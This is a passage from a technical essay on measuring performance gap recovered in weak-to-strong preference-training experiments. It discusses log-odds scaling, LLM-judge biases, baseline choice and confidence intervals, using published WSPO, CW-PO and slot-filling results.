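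Suppose the models again have strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and the opponent's strength is −1 on half the prompts (the easy ones) and 5 on the rest. The models' average win rates are 36.9%, 44.9% and 50.0%, for a PGR of 0.61. Converting these averages to log-odds gives 0.62, which is slightly further from the correct 0.50. An average win rate close to 50% hides the cause of this error. On the easy prompts, the models are near the top of the curve, where the step from floor to student earns more points than the step from student to ceiling. On the hard prompts, they win so rarely that those results hardly affect the average.

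The solution is to compute the log-odds for each prompt and then average them. In the example, the averages are −2, −1 and 0, and PGR is 0.50 again. For AlpacaEval 2, a researcher can do this with the regression's fitted terms. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression can also predict a model's win rate against any other model on the leaderboard. A researcher can therefore check whether PGR changes with the opponent without collecting new judgments, though the result depends on how accurate the regression is.

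Dubois and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare their leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed chatbots, because win probabilities are related to the site's Elo ratings through log-odds rather than linearly. A lead of 400 Elo points means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so one unit of Bradley-Terry strength is about 174 Elo points. Because the two scales are linearly related, PGR is the same on both.

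### MT-Bench and the top of a grading scale

MT-Bench averages a judge's 1-to-10 grades, so there is no opponent to choose. But the step from 8 to 9 isn't necessarily equal to the step from 5 to 6. The scale also stops at 10, so an answer graded 9 can gain only one more point, however much better it becomes. And a judge that sees one answer at a time may give a 9 to two answers that it could easily rank if it saw them together.

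When grades bunch near the top of the scale, a student well short of the ceiling looks closer to it than it is. Suppose the floor, student and ceiling are equally spaced in strength but get grades of 5, 7.5 and 8.5. PGR is then 0.71 instead of 0.50. If the student is better than the ceiling, the same compression understates its lead.

The WSPO study seems to contain an example of this. From the weak floor to the DPO ceiling, the MT-Bench grade rises by 1.67 and the Arena-Hard log-odds by 1.50, or about 1.1 grade points per unit of log-odds. From that ceiling to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the grade rises only from 6.70 to 7.19 while the log-odds rise by another 1.70, or about 0.3 grade points per unit. The student is in this compressed range, which could explain why its PGR is only 1.18 on MT-Bench. But the two benchmarks use different questions, and the student may actually have improved less on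 those in MT-Bench.

LMSYS found that, among 20 leading models, MT-Bench gave non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for only 22.6% of pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. A compressed scale would explain this gap, though MT-Bench's far smaller number of questions may also contribute. MT-Bench's ranking of the models still had a correlation of about 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's, so a good ranking is no evidence that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in quality.

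Taking log-odds can't correct the distortion in a judge's grades, because a grade of 7 out of 10 is not a probability. Rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1 and then taking log-odds would stretch the top of the scale by an arbitrary amount. It is better to have the judge compare the models' answers directly.

### Where log-odds fail

Log-odds are unreliable at very low and very high win rates. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a badly tuned ceiling had a win rate of 0.00, and the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity. Small errors in the win rate also change the log-odds more near 0% and 100%. Going from 2.6% to 3.6% changes them about as much as going from 50% to 58%, so an error of one percentage point in the WSPO experiment's floor would change its log-odds PGR from 1.82 to about 2.05. A researcher could add a few imaginary wins to avoid the infinity, but the number added would largely determine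 the result.

A very strong opponent also wastes comparisons. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed opponent gives no information about how two models compare on prompts where both beat it or both lose to it. If Arena-Hard scores were plain shares of prompts, a floor of 2.6 and a ceiling of 10.7 would mean that both models lost on at least 86% of them. The denominator of PGR would then depend on fewer than 70 of the 500 prompts.

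Ties are a smaller problem. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for them, although they make up more than a third of the votes on Chatbot Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) adds them to the ranking model for this reason. An older extension, the Rao-Kupper model, can be used to estimate how much ties distort PGR. For the models with strengths 0, 1 and 2 and the opponent of strength 3, if two equally strong models would tie 46% of the time, PGR on log-odds is 0.52 when each tie counts as half a win, 0.47 when ties are dropped and 0.50 when they count as losses. Which rule is most accurate depends on how ties arise, but all three results are much closer to the true value of 0.5 than the 0.32 calculated from raw win rates. The same rule has to be used for all three models.

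Cycles are harder to deal with. If a judge usually prefers model A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can describe its preferences, and the size of the gap between floor and ceiling depends on which opponent they are compared with. This might happen if one model is more accurate, another is friendlier and the third is more concise. Arena-Hard fits a Bradley-Terry model, but it can't reveal a cycle because it compares every model with the same opponent. Each model's strength only has to match one result, so the fit always succeeds.

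To test whether a strength scale is reasonable for the three models, a researcher can compare the ceiling with the student, the student with the floor, and the ceiling with the floor directly. *Preference learning made easy* gives a similar example, in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. In log-odds, 0.41 plus 0.85 is about 1.25. If the log-odds from the first two comparisons add up to roughly the result of the third, the scale is reasonable. If they don't, the study should report the three win rates and leave PGR out.

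### The case for win rate

*Preference learning made easy*, by Zhang and Ranganath, argues that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify without further assumptions. The data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and a record of which response was preferred. The paper sets two conditions for a measure of quality. With one prompt and one response from each side, a model's score must rise with the probability that its response is preferred. Over many prompts and responses, each case must count in proportion to how often it occurs, so a terrible answer that a model gives one time in ten should carry a tenth of the weight in its score.

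They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions are averages of h(p), where p is the probability that the model's response beats the opponent's in a single comparison and h is any increasing function. When h(p) = p, this average is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition because the model might never write those responses.

This is a good argument for judging writers by win rate, but it also exposes a weakness in the log-odds repair. The function h has to be applied to each comparison before averaging. The repair takes the log-odds of the averaged win rate instead, which breaks the second condition. Suppose a system flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether the floor model or the ceiling model answers. Against the opponent of strength 3, its win rate is halfway between the two models' win rates, but its PGR on log-odds is 0.66.

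The coin flip also gives PGR on win rates a clear meaning. A value of 0.32 means that the student beats a particular competitor as often as a system that uses the ceiling model for a random 32% of prompts and the floor model for the rest. That may be the right number for a developer who only cares about beating that competitor. But against a weaker competitor, the same student matches a system that uses the ceiling model for 68% of prompts. The student's ability is the same in both cases, so neither figure can be the share of the supervisor-to-ceiling gap in ability that weak supervision recovered.

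Zhang and Ranganath's theorem doesn't determine which figure to use, because it doesn't specify h. They note that different choices of h stretch some differences in preference probability and shrink others. This is harmless for their purpose of finding the best model. They show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, every choice of h leads to the same best possible model, which is also the best against every opponent. But PGR depends on the distances between models that are mostly not the best possible, and those distances change with h even when the Bradley-Terry model holds perfectly, as in the three-opponent example.

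If h is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average is the model's mean reward minus the opponent's. The opponent's mean reward is constant, so it cancels in PGR. The average gold reward is therefore a better input to PGR than a win rate, if the reward model's preference probabilities are accurate. It also correctly handles prompts of varying difficulty and the coin-flip system.

The drawback of computing PGR from gold rewards is that it treats equal changes in log-odds as equally valuable. A rise from a 0.1% chance of winning to 1% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, although a user would hardly notice the first. If the student improves mostly on prompts where it still nearly always loses, its PGR could be high while its answers to those prompts remain useless. A study that computes PGR from gold rewards should therefore also report win rates. A study that has only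 win rates should choose an opponent about midway between the floor and the ceiling, where the relationship between win rate and reward is closest to linear, and check that computing PGR from log-odds gives a similar result.

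## How a judge's preferences for particular models change the result

Using log-odds or gold rewards can correct a curved scale, but it doesn't help if the judge prefers one of the three models for reasons unrelated to quality. Such a preference works like a bonus added to that model's score. Suppose the floor, student and ceiling deserve scores of 20, 30 and 40, and a biased judge adds 4 points to some of them:

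| Who gets the bonus | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.50 |
| All three | 24 | 34 | 44 | 0.50 |
| Student only | 20 | 34 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling only | 20 | 30 | 44 | 0.42 |
| Floor only | 24 | 30 | 40 | 0.38 |
| Student and ceiling | 20 | 34 | 44 | 0.58 |

A judge's bias changes PGR only when it is unequal across the models being compared. A bonus to the student alone raises PGR by the bonus divided by the gap between floor and ceiling. Here, a 4-point bonus and a 20-point gap raise PGR by 0.20. If the gap were 4 points, the same bonus would raise PGR by 1.0.

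Some unequal bonuses also leave PGR unchanged. If the judge adds nothing to the floor's score, 2 points to the student's and 4 to the ceiling's, PGR is 12/24, which is still 0.50. This happens whenever a judge exaggerates all differences between scores by the same proportion.

### Judges and related models

LLM judges often favour text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers.

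Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model family by keeping the writer fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. Controlling for answer length and for human verdicts did not shrink the effect. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading, because a family that writes well gets support from every judge. By that measure, the Qwen judge seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all.

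Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave a token of an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, though they warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes it.

Other studies find that the bias varies a lot between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its relatives down by 2.8. Judges' bias towards their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from −38% to +90% in *UDA* (2025). Researchers therefore have no standard correction to subtract. Hiding the models'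 names removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the floor, student and ceiling all come from one family, so a related judge should favour all three and much of the bias should cancel. For example, Zhu and colleagues' second judge for WSPO, Qwen2.5-72B, graded three Qwen2 models. The bias is a greater problem when the weak model comes from another family. A judge related to the strong model then favours the student and the ceiling but not the floor, as in the last row of the table. A judge related to the weak model favours the floor, and perhaps a student that has learned to write like it.

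The judge may also be related to the reference opponent. Zhu and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o mini, compared their models with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. If it favoured GPT-4 by 0.3 in log-odds, about the size of the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found, all three Qwen2 models would have scored too low. Correcting for this bias would lower the win-rate PGR in the base-model experiment from 3.26 to 3.07 but leave the log-odds PGR at 1.82.

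### Judges that supplied the training data

A judge can favour a model from another family if that model learned from the judge's own text or labels. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the fine-tuned copies.

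Leakage is measured as the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the average were 50%, the student's own teacher would give it a win rate of 61.8% and the other judge 38.2%. For GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was close to zero, so it is common but not universal. It was larger on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics, which makes it a problem for measuring how well a student writes.

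The excess depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher and on what the teacher supplied:

| Link between teacher and judge | Training | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Same family, same series | SFT on the teacher's answers | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | SFT on the teacher's answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on the teacher's labels | 5.2% |

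The test in the last row most closely resembles training a ceiling model on AI preferences. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, then used DPO on pairs of answers that the teacher had labelled but not written. The leakage was much smaller than when the student imitated the teacher's answers.

This bias should inflate the score that a GPT-4 judge gives a ceiling trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. That would lower PGR for a student that falls short of the ceiling. But in the WSPO experiments, the other two models also learned from GPT-4's ratings, the weak model through DPO and the student by copying the weak model's change. Because WSPO amplifies that change, the student may even have learned GPT-4's preferences more strongly than the ceiling did.

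In their UltraFeedback experiments on confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), Afzali and colleagues train the ceiling on labels they call "human", but GPT-4 produced those labels and is also one of the judges. The student's connection to GPT-4 is less direct, because it learns from a weak model trained on 30% of the labels. Any leakage should therefore favour the ceiling, yet the student beat it in five of the six UltraFeedback comparisons that GPT-4 judged.

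Leakage was also greatest in the smallest students that Li and colleagues tested. If a small floor model imitated text from the judge's model family, the judge could inflate its score more than the ceiling's, which would understate the student's recovery.

### Length and style

Many judges prefer longer answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges by adding the same harmless filler to responses. The measured bias towards longer text was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax judges. Stronger judges are less easily swayed by length, but they still have the bias.

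Length has a large effect on PGR in the WSPO experiment with Qwen2 base models, as the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 show. The PGR values are calculated from the published scores:

| | Raw | Length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model after DPO | 4.79 | 5.56 | +0.77 |
| Strong model after SFT | 5.65 | 11.54 | +5.89 |
| Strong model after DPO (ceiling) | 8.45 | 14.06 | +5.61 |
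| WSPO student | 26.68 | 26.77 | +0.09 |
| Student's PGR, weak floor | 5.98 | 2.50 | |
| Student's PGR, SFT floor | 7.51 | 6.04 | |

Length control reduces PGR here mainly by raising the ceiling's score. The ceiling gains 5.61 points, probably because the judge had marked its answers down for being short, while the long-winded student's score barely changes. With the weak model as the floor, the gap between floor and ceiling more than doubles, from 3.66 to 8.50 points, but the student's lead over the floor stays at about 21 points.

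Length control matters less when the SFT model is the floor. The floor and ceiling both gain nearly 6 points, so the gains cancel as in the first table and the gap hardly changes. The student still loses some of its lead over the floor.

The effect also depends on the models. In Zhu and colleagues' Llama experiment, with the weak model as the floor, PGR is 1.17 on raw win rates and 1.14 on length-controlled ones. With the starting model as the floor, the values are 1.96 and 1.49, mainly because the gap between floor and ceiling is only 3 to 6 points.

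The length-controlled figure is usually better, but it can overcorrect. If a student writes longer answers because it has learned to include useful details, controlling for length also removes some of the real improvement. In the Qwen2 experiment, the student beat the ceiling both with and without length control, so length alone can't explain that result.

Style can matter as much as length. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning, then had the judges evaluate them again. Removing the original style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. When asked, the judges could hardly identify their own students' writing, so they seem to favour it without recognizing it.

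### Answer order

In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose the response they saw first 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random mistakes alone can't explain a rate this high, because if a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, as would be expected of a judge that picks the first response about 88% of the time whatever the text. Better judges are more stable, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

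If a benchmark shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, position bias mostly averages out. The bias is easy to overlook when the floor model is also the opponent. The floor then scores 50% by definition, without any judging, while position still affects the student's and ceiling's scores. Suppose the student and ceiling would score 55% and 60% without the bias, for a PGR of 0.50. If the judge adds 5 points to whichever response comes first, and their responses always come first, they score 60% and 65%, and PGR rises to 0.67.

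### CW-PO under two judges

The CW-PO experiments use this design, with an SFT baseline as the opponent. Afzali and colleagues mainly used a reward model as the judge, but they also report win rates from GPT-4, with a prompt that always puts the trained model's response first.

The table shows their results with DPO, for students with 13 and 14 billion parameters. The weak labellers were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, and each cell gives the reward model's win rate followed by GPT-4's. The PGR values are calculated here for the confidence-weighted student, with 50% as the floor:

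| Student and dataset | Human labels (ceiling) | Plain weak labels | Confidence-weighted | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, HH-RLHF | 56.9 / 43.9 | 56.7 / 44.6 | 61.3 / 51.9 | 1.64 / −0.31 |
| OPT-13B, TL;DR | 57.0 / 55.7 | 53.5 / 52.8 | 56.6 / 52.8 | 0.94 / 0.49 |
| OPT-13B, UltraFeedback | 61.3 / 59.8 | 63.4 / 64.7 | 63.1 / 64.3 | 1.16 / 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HH-RLHF | 78.8 / 75.9 | 81.4 / 80.7 | 80.6 / 79.7 | 1.06 / 1.15 |
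| Qwen2.5-14B, TL;DR | 64.2 / 80.8 | 64.8 / 81.8 | 66.0 / 86.5 | 1.13 / 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, UltraFeedback | 78.1 / 76.8 | 78.3 / 79.5 | 80.1 / 83.2 | 1.07 / 1.24 |

The first row shows that PGR can rank students in the wrong order. According to the reward model, human labels improved OPT-13B and confidence-weighted labels improved it more. According to GPT-4, the model trained on human labels lost to its baseline on most prompts, so the score meant to be the ceiling is below the floor. As a result, the confidence-weighted student has a PGR of −0.31, although it is the only one of the three models that beat the baseline. The student trained on plain weak labels lost to the baseline but has a PGR of 0.89.

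Both judges rated the confidence-weighted student above the model trained on human labels, by 4.4 and 8.0 points. But they differ on whether training on human labels helped at all, and PGR can't be calculated without knowing that.

For Qwen2.5-14B, PGR values are similar under the two judges because the performance gaps are 14 to 31 points wide. Awuni and colleagues found an average family bonus of 6.7 points. If a judge favoured the student by that much, PGR on HH-RLHF, calculated from the reward model's scores, would rise by 0.23 for Qwen2.5-14B and by 0.97 for OPT-13B.

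Afzali and colleagues repeated the experiments with IPO and rDPO, two relatives of DPO, for 18 comparisons in total. The confidence-weighted student beat the model trained on human labels in 17 of them according to the reward model and in 16 according to GPT-4. This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on the choice of judge. The student trained on plain weak labels beat the human-label model in only 10 comparisons according to the reward model and 9 according to GPT-4, and the two judges ranked the models differently in five. The largest gap between the judges was for OPT-13B trained with IPO on HH-RLHF, where the student with plain weak labels beat its baseline on 62.8% of prompts according to the reward model and 33.5% according to GPT-4.

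### Different baselines for different labels

The win rates may also have different baselines, which would be a problem whatever the judge's taste. Before preference training, Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned the model for human labels on responses that people preferred, and each model for weak labels on responses that its weak labeller preferred. The paper measures win rates against "the SFT model" and doesn't mention a baseline shared by all the models. If each model competed against its own SFT version, the win rates aren't directly comparable.

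SFT on human-chosen responses may give a better baseline, which is harder to beat, and this could reverse the result. When the reward model is the judge, the students' win rates are 56.9% and 61.3%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two students would be equally good if the human-label baseline beat the weak-label baseline on only 54.5% of prompts. When GPT-4 is the judge, the win rates are 43.9% and 51.9%, and the human-label baseline would have to win on 58% of prompts.

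On HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues trained the labeller that produced the plain weak labels by Tao and Li's method, and it agreed with people on only 52.1% of pairs, barely above chance. Yet the OPT-13B student trained on its labels beat its baseline 56.7% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the student trained on human labels. The labels may hardly matter for this model, or the student trained on weak labels may have had an easier baseline to beat because it started by imitating responses chosen almost at random.

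GPT-4's baseline is even less certain. The table of win rates lists the opponent as the SFT baseline, but the printed prompt takes the opponent's response from a field called "chosen", which is also the paper's term for the preferred response in a training pair. If the opponent was that preferred response, 50% is not the floor.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Afzali and colleagues directly compared the gold rewards of responses from the confidence-weighted student and the model trained on human labels. The student scored higher on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets they tested. For this model, at least, the advantage over human labels doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, though it still depends on the reward model.

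The fix is to compare every model, including the SFT model itself, against the same SFT model. To score the SFT model, a researcher can generate two sets of responses from it and have the judge compare them in the usual positions. If the first set wins 56% of the time, the floor for this judge is 56% rather than 50%.

### Reducing the bias

Using four equally weighted judges from several model families, with only one related to the student, shrinks a family bonus of 6.7 points to about 1.7. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel when one judge shared a family with a candidate.

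A panel can't remove a taste that its members share, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli also found about two independent votes on a set of preference pairs. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. Two or three judges with different preferences are therefore worth having, but nine that all prefer long answers will tend to agree on the wrong winner when the longer answer is worse.

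Showing each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments and removes any pure preference for a position. If the two verdicts disagree, the usual rule is to call a tie, which also discards any real preference the judge had. With a judge like Gemma, most pairs would become ties. Dropping the pairs with conflicting verdicts isn't a good solution, because the rest are a biased sample. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, dropping them roughly tripled the measured family effect, to 21.1 points.

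A statistical adjustment for length and style only removes the features somebody thought to include. Rewriting all responses in a neutral style covers more, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also explores changing style to reduce judges' preference for their own text. But the evidence for rewriting is mixed. It halved leakage in one test by Li and colleagues, but in another, which used human verdicts as the standard, the judge's bias rose slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7. Asking the judge to be fair didn't help either. The best method they tried, estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and subtracting it, reduced the bias to 7.3.

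**Human spot checks.** People should compare a sample of responses from each of the three models with the opponent's, to show whether the judge overrates one of the three. Overall agreement between people and the judge is not enough, because a judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs could still make most of its mistakes in the student's favour.

Only large biases can be detected with small samples. With 100 prompts per model, the human win rate is uncertain by about 5 points, which is about as large as many of the biases described here. Human judgments are also inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs, dropped one researcher for unreliable work, and found that the other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs.

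### When the judge changes

A judge may become less accurate when it evaluates newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to pick the correct answer from a pair. They trained these judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across every combination of judge and training method. Training on the newer models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points and lowered accuracy on the older models' answers by at most 3.3 points.

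Those tests used questions with right answers and judges fine-tuned to judge, so the losses may be different for essays or for a general model that a researcher prompts. But the pattern is a problem for PGR, because an outdated judge may easily tell the weak floor from the other two models and still struggle to separate the student from the ceiling. If it scores those two about equally, PGR will be close to 1 however much performance the student has recovered.

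A newer version of a judge model is not necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax models as judges and found no reliable gain from any release to the next. Among Qwen3 models, the only clear gain came from increasing the size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and no judge was best on all four of their datasets.

Whichever judge a researcher chooses has to rescore the floor, student and ceiling on the same responses and with the same prompt. Copying an old baseline from a published table can badly distort the measured gain. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o mini gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct 39.7 before WSPO and 49.6 after it, while Qwen2.5-72B gave it 34.4 and 45.2. The gain is about 10 points with either judge, but combining GPT-4o mini's starting score with Qwen2.5-72B's student score would give a gain of only 5.5 points.

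## Putting error bars on a recovered fraction

PGR has random error even with an unbiased judge and a well-chosen scale. Suppose the floor, student and ceiling have win rates of 50%, 55% and 60%, each with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2 points. PGR is then 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.98.

### Why the ratio is unstable

If the three errors are independent and small compared with the gap between floor and ceiling, then

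standard error of PGR ≈ √(s_student² + PGR² × s_ceiling² + (1 − PGR)² × s_floor²) / (ceiling − floor)

where each s is the standard error of that model's score. In the example this is √(4 + 1 + 1)/10, or 0.245, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction. An error in the ceiling matters most when PGR is near 1, and an error in the floor matters most when it is near 0. Halving the gap doubles the error.

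The approximation fails when the gap could be close to zero. With a floor of 50, a student at 52 and a ceiling of 54, PGR is 0.5. If the ceiling had measured 3 points lower, PGR would be 2, and if it had measured 5 points lower, −2. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to the statistics of such fractions, explains that a ratio has no well-defined mean or variance if its denominator is normally distributed. Averaging many unstable ratios may therefore not help. If the numerator and denominator are just independent noise centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more reliable than a single one.

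### Prompts, responses, judges and training runs

The error from the choice of prompts is the easiest to calculate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have included. For a win rate p on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Tao and Li's GPT-4 comparison used 100 prompts, so a win rate of 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way.

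| Number of prompts | 95% margin at a 50% win rate | 95% margin at a 10% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (MT-Bench's questions, if used for comparisons) | ±11.0 points | ±6.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | ±3.5 | ±2.1 |

These margins are slightly too wide for benchmarks that give partial credit, because partial scores vary less than wins and losses. Arena-Hard judges each of its 500 prompts twice, but the two judgments are related, so they don't count as 1,000 independent results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, keeps related results together when it resamples, because treating them as independent underestimates the error.

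Using the same prompts for every model helps, because models tend to find the same prompts hard. Miller's formula for the difference between two scores is

√(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × correlation × s_A × s_B)

For two models that score near 50% on 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points if their results are uncorrelated and 2.2 if the correlation is 0.5.

A model's responses to the same prompt also vary in quality. Miller suggests sampling several responses per prompt and averaging their scores. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, a second response cuts the total variance by a third, and adding more can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten runs, because scores on mathematics tests varied widely when averaged over only one or two runs. A benchmark with hundreds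 of prompts probably needs fewer. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always picks the most likely token, is a poor alternative because it changes the behaviour being measured.

Judges are inconsistent even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave judges identical inputs ten times. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts, compared with 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of this noise averaged out, and none of the ten models Gemini judged switched between beating and losing to the benchmark's opponent. But four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs on each leaderboard were too close to rank reliably, mainly because there were too few prompts.

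Rerunning one judge doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in two applications, so the corrected errors were about two to three times as large. Adding more prompts can't fix this, and it makes the uncorrected error bars even narrower.

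Finally, results vary between training runs because the random seed affects the order of the training examples, among other things. Error bars that capture only variation across prompts describe one trained student. Supporting a claim about a training method requires training several students with different seeds, and estimating the ceiling requires several runs too.

### Slot filling with three seeds

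Cui and colleagues report PGR values for generated output with repeated training runs, which is rare. Their slot-filling models label parts of requests to a home assistant. Given "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", the right output labels "3 and 45 pm" as the time. The score, SLU-F1, combines word-level and character-level matches, so a nearly correct answer gets partial credit.

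Cui and colleagues trained five weak models, with 0.8 billion to about 1.3 billion parameters, on 2,000 requests with correct answers. The weak models then labelled another 2,000 requests for the student, Llama-2-7B. The ceiling, Llama-2-7B trained on correct answers, scored 0.748. Each student was trained with three seeds, and the table shows means and standard deviations. The last column shows results with an added training term that rewards the student's own confident predictions.

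| Supervisor | Weak floor | Student's F1 | PGR | PGR with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.660 | 0.687 ± 0.011 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.15 ± 0.14 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.665 | 0.660 ± 0.059 | −0.07 ± 0.72 | 0.37 ± 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.680 | 0.702 ± 0.007 | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.32 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.651 | 0.690 ± 0.021 | 0.40 ± 0.22 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| TinyLlama | 0.676 | 0.667 ± 0.006 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | −0.25 ± 0.22 |
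| All five, separate labels | all five | 0.716 ± 0.010 | 0.61 ± 0.12 | 0.33 ± 0.14 |
| All five, one joint label | all five | 0.671 ± 0.010 | 0.04 ± 0.12 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| All five, Bayesian | all five | 0.718 ± 0.014 | 0.63 ± 0.17 | 0.67 ± 0.17 |

Dividing by a small gap magnifies the variation between runs. The OPT-1.3B student's F1 varied by 0.059, about 71% of its gap of 0.083. With only three runs, the 95% interval for its average PGR is roughly −1.8 to 1.7, so we can't tell whether this student recovered the whole gap or did much worse than its supervisor.

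One row is also inconsistent. An F1 of 0.667 for TinyLlama's student would give a PGR of −0.13, not the published 0.00. Readers need the published raw scores to catch such errors.

Cui and colleagues then used conservative DPO, which allows for some reversed labels, on the three Bayesian students. Mean F1 rose from 0.721 to 0.724, and PGR from 0.668 to 0.705. The PGR increase is larger only because it is the F1 increase multiplied by about 12. The individual students' F1 scores rose from 0.706 to 0.707, from 0.730 to 0.733, and from 0.728 to 0.733. If each student were equally likely to get better or worse, all three would improve one time in eight. The 95% interval for the average change in PGR is about −0.02 to 0.10, so conservative DPO may have helped a little or not at all.

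The final PGR of 0.705 has a published standard deviation of 0.187, which describes the spread between runs. The 95% interval for the mean of three runs is about 0.24 to 1.17. This is still too narrow, because the published errors treat the floors and the ceiling as exact. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. If the ceiling came from a single run and varied as much as the student does, the standard error of PGR would rise from about 0.11 to 0.17.

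### Five floors for one student

Each of the five weak supervisors provides a possible floor, so Cui and colleagues calculate a PGR from each one and average the results. The values below use the rounded F1 scores, so the averages differ slightly from the published ones.

| Floor | Gap to ceiling | PGR before conservative DPO | PGR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.097 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.088 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
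| OPT-1.3B | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| TinyLlama | 0.072 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.068 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The choice of floor changes the final PGR by about 0.10, nearly three times as much as conservative DPO did. Using the best weak model as the floor gives the lowest PGR, 0.65. This is the most informative single floor here, because a developer with all five models could have used the best one.

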